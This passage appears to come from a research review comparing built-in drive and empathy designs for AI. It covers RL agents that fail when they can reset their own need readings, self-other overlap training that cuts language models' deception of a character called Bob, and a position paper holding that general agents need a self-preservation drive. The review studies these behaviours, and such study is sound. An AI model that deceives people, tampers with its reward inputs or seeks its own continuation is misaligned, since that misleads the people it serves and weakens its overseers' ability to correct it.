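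The agents didn't find such a plan. With the reset action, they learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. The agents didn't behave much like addicts. In one setting they pressed the button on 6% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. Their behaviour stayed close to random to the end of training, so Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task rather than learned to tamper. One plausible reason is that easy relief removes much of the reward for relieving a need properly, by picking up the key or opening the door.

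With the task reward alone, the agent succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding built-in needs raised this to 20 when the agent had no way to reset them, but lowered it to 1 when it did. The reset changed the need levels used in the reward formula, not the formula itself, so locking a module's code would not have prevented the failure. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3.

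Some agents without the reset action kept picking up and dropping the key when their needs grew quickly. At one growth rate, this happened in 18 of 20 runs. The habit relieved one need while the other two rose, which reduced the agents' total reward. It didn't last in the second task, although Metoyer had predicted that it would. Of the 23 hypotheses registered in advance, the experiments didn't support 9, including this one. The study covers two small worlds and one learning algorithm, which is too little to predict how a very different learner would respond.

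Metoyer's agent combined its needs into a single reward. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which each need has its own sub-agent and the sub-agents compete to choose the next action. According to *Artificial Id*, agents of this kind cope well with changing surroundings and with a growing number of conflicting needs.

### Making another agent's hunger count

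An agent that has only its own needs gains nothing by sharing food. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested what would change that, using a simulation inspired by capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat the food or pass it on. The other, the Partner, can only wait. In some versions, the Partner's drive also counts towards the Possessor's:

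D = D[own] + 0.5 × D[partner]

A hungry agent has a drive of about 3.00 and a fed one about 0.05. Feeding a hungry Partner therefore lowers the Possessor's total drive by about 1.47, half the reduction the Possessor gets from eating when it is hungry itself.

The Possessor rarely passed food when it could see that the Partner was hungry but didn't share the Partner's drive. It passed food far too often when it shared the drive but couldn't see the Partner's state. When it shared the drive and could see the Partner's state, it passed food mainly when the Partner needed it. The pattern was similar in two larger worlds. In one, accidents sometimes left an agent unable to move, and agents with a shared drive fetched food for a stranded partner.

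The main result is almost inevitable, because a reward that ignores the Partner gives no reason to help. It still clearly shows that a system can know about a need without being motivated to meet it, and that a designer has to supply that motivation.

The homeostatic target also avoids one danger of sympathy, which is that Byrnes's Sympathy Reward alone could favour ever more pleasure. In the grid version, the target for energy is 0 and the drive is the squared distance from it. Food worth 0.1 lowers the drive of a Partner at −0.1 from 0.01 to 0, but raises the drive of a Partner already at 0 to 0.01, so the Possessor has no reason to overfeed anyone. This is harder to apply to people, because nobody knows the right target for a good life as precisely as the simulation specifies the right amount of energy.

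In the last experiment, the Possessor could no longer read the Partner's energy directly. A fixed network with random weights turned each agent's energy into five numbers, which stood in for a facial expression. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoding to the Partner. This resembles Byrnes's idea that people recognise a feeling in others through their own version of it. In the grid world, pairs survived for an average of 2,812 steps when the Possessor decoded the Partner's state and shared the Partner's drive, and 342 when it decoded the state without sharing the drive.

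An untrained decoder still gave an average of 1,182 steps, so reading the Partner accurately accounts for only part of the benefit. This result surprised Yoshida and Man, who say that explaining it will take further experiments. The method also depends on both agents having the same expression network, and neither agent can fake an expression. A robot working for a family would not share an expression network with them, and family members could fake their expressions.

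### Self-other overlap in language models

Researchers at the company AE Studio have also tested something like built-in empathy in language models. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) started from the finding that unusually altruistic people show more similar brain activity for their own distress and for other people's. The team trained language models to process statements about the models themselves and statements about others more similarly.

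The training prompts come in pairs. In one, the model is planning to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob is planning the theft and the model has to suggest a room to him. Training reduces the average squared difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts at one layer. For example, if two units had activities of 1 and 3 on the first prompt and 2 and 1 on the second, the average squared difference would be (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5.

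In the test story, the model is in a house with Bob. Both want an expensive object, but only the model knows where it is, and Bob asks. The researchers counted it as deception if the model pointed him to the room with a cheap object. They trained each model five times and tested every version on 250 variations of the story. They also tried a story about a treasure hunt.

| Model (parameters) | Deceptive before | With a request to be honest | After training | After training, treasure hunt |
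|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion) | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

All three models were deceptive in nearly every treasure hunt before training. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports different deception rates for Mistral in the burglar story, 95.2% before training and 15.9% after, so the starting rate may depend a good deal on details of the test.

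The training did little damage to general ability. Scores on a standard test of conversation rose slightly for Mistral, from 7.26 to 7.3, and fell from 8.81 to 8.4 for Gemma and from 8.96 to 8.5 for CalmeRys. The models could also still tell Bob's point of view from their own. When Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always correctly identified where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time.

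These effects are large for a method that takes little compute, and for the two bigger models they carried over to stories outside the training material. But Mistral's failure on the treasure hunt shows that a model can stop deceiving Bob in the burglary scenario without becoming honest in general. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple and leave tests on models that conceal their intentions over long periods to future work.

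Their second experiment raises a doubt about what overlap does. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that can't tell them apart follows the blue agent. The researchers rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one into a trap, then added overlap training while keeping that reward. The blue agent came to behave much more like an honest one. But the training made the blue agent's internal activity with the red agent nearby more like its activity with the red agent out of sight, which pushed it to react less to the red agent's presence. The result therefore fits indifference at least as well as empathy, since an agent that takes no notice of its companion can't lure it into a trap or come to its aid.

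It is also unclear whether overlap would last in a capable learner, since in Byrnes's account empathy would fade if learning weren't switched off at certain moments. *Against empathy-by-default* compares telling your own happiness from somebody else's to telling tofu from feta, which adults do easily. Later training that rewards a model for telling itself apart from Bob could likewise undo the overlap.

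The study has a more basic limit as a test of the two-part architecture, because overlap training adds no separate module. It changes the learner itself through small sets of extra weights inside the network. Activation steering at least keeps a controller running beside the model.

### A drive that adapts to its surroundings

*Artificial Id* proposes a system whose source of motivation, a drive, is separate from its language model. The drive determines whether the system continues a pursuit, drops it or takes up another, and the language model works out how to go about the chosen pursuit. The paper's experiment leaves out the language model and tests whether a useful drive can arise in a controller with only 20 parameters.

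Each controller steers a simulated bacterium around a dish containing food until a timer runs out. The timer counts down twenty times more slowly near food. When it runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller takes over the same body. Controllers get no reward for finding food, but those that stay near it last longer and leave more copies.

In the first version, a rough guidance signal already pulled the body towards the food. The population settled on a constant backward push instead of learning to steer by its senses. The push stopped the body from turning and left it hovering just inside the feeding area. A hand-built steering program did better, so selection had found an easy solution that was not the best one.

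The second version used out-of-date guidance, so the trick no longer worked well. The controllers then learned to use their food sensor. In three runs, they spent 68% to 86% of the time near food, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push and 67.4% for a hand-built program.

The third version swapped the sensor's left and right halfway through. Controllers that had stopped evolving steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it. Populations that kept evolving recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs. When the food moved to a different source instead, evolving populations spent 54% to 80% of the time near it, and those that had stopped evolving spent 17% to 43%.

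The frozen part was a learned link between sensor and movement, so the result is not evidence against fixed modules. The rule that food slows the clock stayed the same throughout and allowed the population to recover. That rule is the closest equivalent to a steering module in the two-part design, and the controllers are the learner. The experiment therefore supports combining a fixed source of feedback with continued learning. The clock also responded to the food itself, not to the reversed sensor, which protected the feedback from the reversal. Metoyer's agents had no such protection because they could change the readings that determined their reward.

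These results all come from three runs with one simulated body, and none of them involve people or their welfare. The preprint also does not test the boundary of permissions, trusted signals and hard constraints that is supposed to keep the combined system safe.

### Designs that nobody has tested

*Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) centres on a reward for kindness. The design divides a single language model's heads (units that work in parallel within each layer) into three groups. Prediction heads learn only from prediction errors, and they can simulate what happens next but can't act. Behaviour heads produce the model's replies and learn from both reward and prediction errors. Perception heads serve the other two groups and also learn from both reward and prediction errors.

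Hewson expects the prediction heads to give impartial forecasts because reward doesn't train them. Without this separation, a world model could learn to predict whatever scores well, a danger LeCun's design also faces. But the separation is incomplete, because reward still changes the perception heads and other shared weights that the predictions depend on.

The model's built-in aim is to maximise the future rewards of everyone it knows. It can't observe those rewards, so after writing a reply, it swaps the names in the conversation to put itself in the other person's place, predicts how it would respond, and estimates the reward it would receive. This estimate then trains the behaviour heads.

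This works only to the extent that the person and the model find similar things rewarding, which Hewson assumes. Where they differ, the model might offer what it would find rewarding itself, even if that doesn't help the person. Hewson calls it crucial to infer what other people actually find rewarding, but leaves the method for later. Hewson also states that the approach "lacks experimental validation", has no proof of safety and doesn't fit current model architectures. A model that pursued kindness would follow its prompts less closely, so it would need new guardrails. Only the objective is fixed, while every group of heads keeps learning.

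In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) propose separating prediction from action more cleanly. A language model can write that an avocado is soft, but it has never pressed one. The researchers would therefore add a world model with several levels, from fast details to slow abstractions, and a separate policy network at each level to choose actions. Each policy sends a copy of its chosen action to the world model, which predicts the result, and the system compares this prediction with what happens. The top level has a memory for important episodes. The language model could be part of this hierarchy or an outside program that puts the hierarchy's contents into words.

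The proposal's argument against using a single network for everything is that fine-tuning a predictive model on human preferences makes it a less faithful model of its data. Earlier systems built on the same theory of the cortex learned to divide objects into parts and to plan routes through buildings. Keeping prediction separate from action helped them reuse a world model in new tasks. Nobody has tested the full proposal with a language model. The proposal also has no built-in values. Its policies pick actions that suit the current task, but nothing in the design determines which tasks are worth doing.

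*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025), a position paper, argues for built-in values but doesn't propose an architecture. Minai argues that people can't expect perfect behaviour from a generally intelligent machine, any more than from a person or a trained dog, and that the realistic goal is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. One of his three principles is to give machines innate features, some possibly immutable, that would limit or expose misbehaviour before it becomes dangerous. Another is to teach ethics from the beginning and in stages, as people do with children, instead of correcting a finished model.

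Minai is not confident that built-in features would last, because a machine that keeps learning could gradually dilute its "factory settings" for good behaviour or choose to abandon them. Minai also thinks that any generally intelligent agent will need a drive to preserve itself, which Sarma and Hay, following Stuart Russell, hoped to leave out. Minai's paper names no feature that would be both immutable and useful, and it describes no experiment.

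### How the systems compare

None of these systems combines a separate, fixed module with social values and a test under distribution shift.

| System | Separate module? | Fixed? | Social values? | Tested under distribution shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instinct networks (Grbic and Risi) | Yes | Yes, once trained | No | Partly: new tasks, but familiar hazards |
| Three needs (Metoyer) | Yes, a reward formula | Yes, but the agent could reset its inputs | No | No |
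| Shared drive (Yoshida and Man) | Yes, a reward formula | The formula is; the decoder learns | Yes, a partner's energy | No |
| Self-other overlap (Carauleanu and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, honesty | Partly: new stories, with mixed results |
| Adaptive drive (*Artificial Id*) | Yes in the proposal; tested alone | No, though the survival rule is | No | Yes: reversed sensor and moved food |
| Kindness objective (Hewson) | No, heads within one network | Only the objective | Yes, kindness | No, untested |
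| World model and policies (Rao and colleagues) | Yes, but none for values | No | No | No, untested |
| Innate features (Minai) | Not specified | Possibly | Yes, in principle | No, untested |
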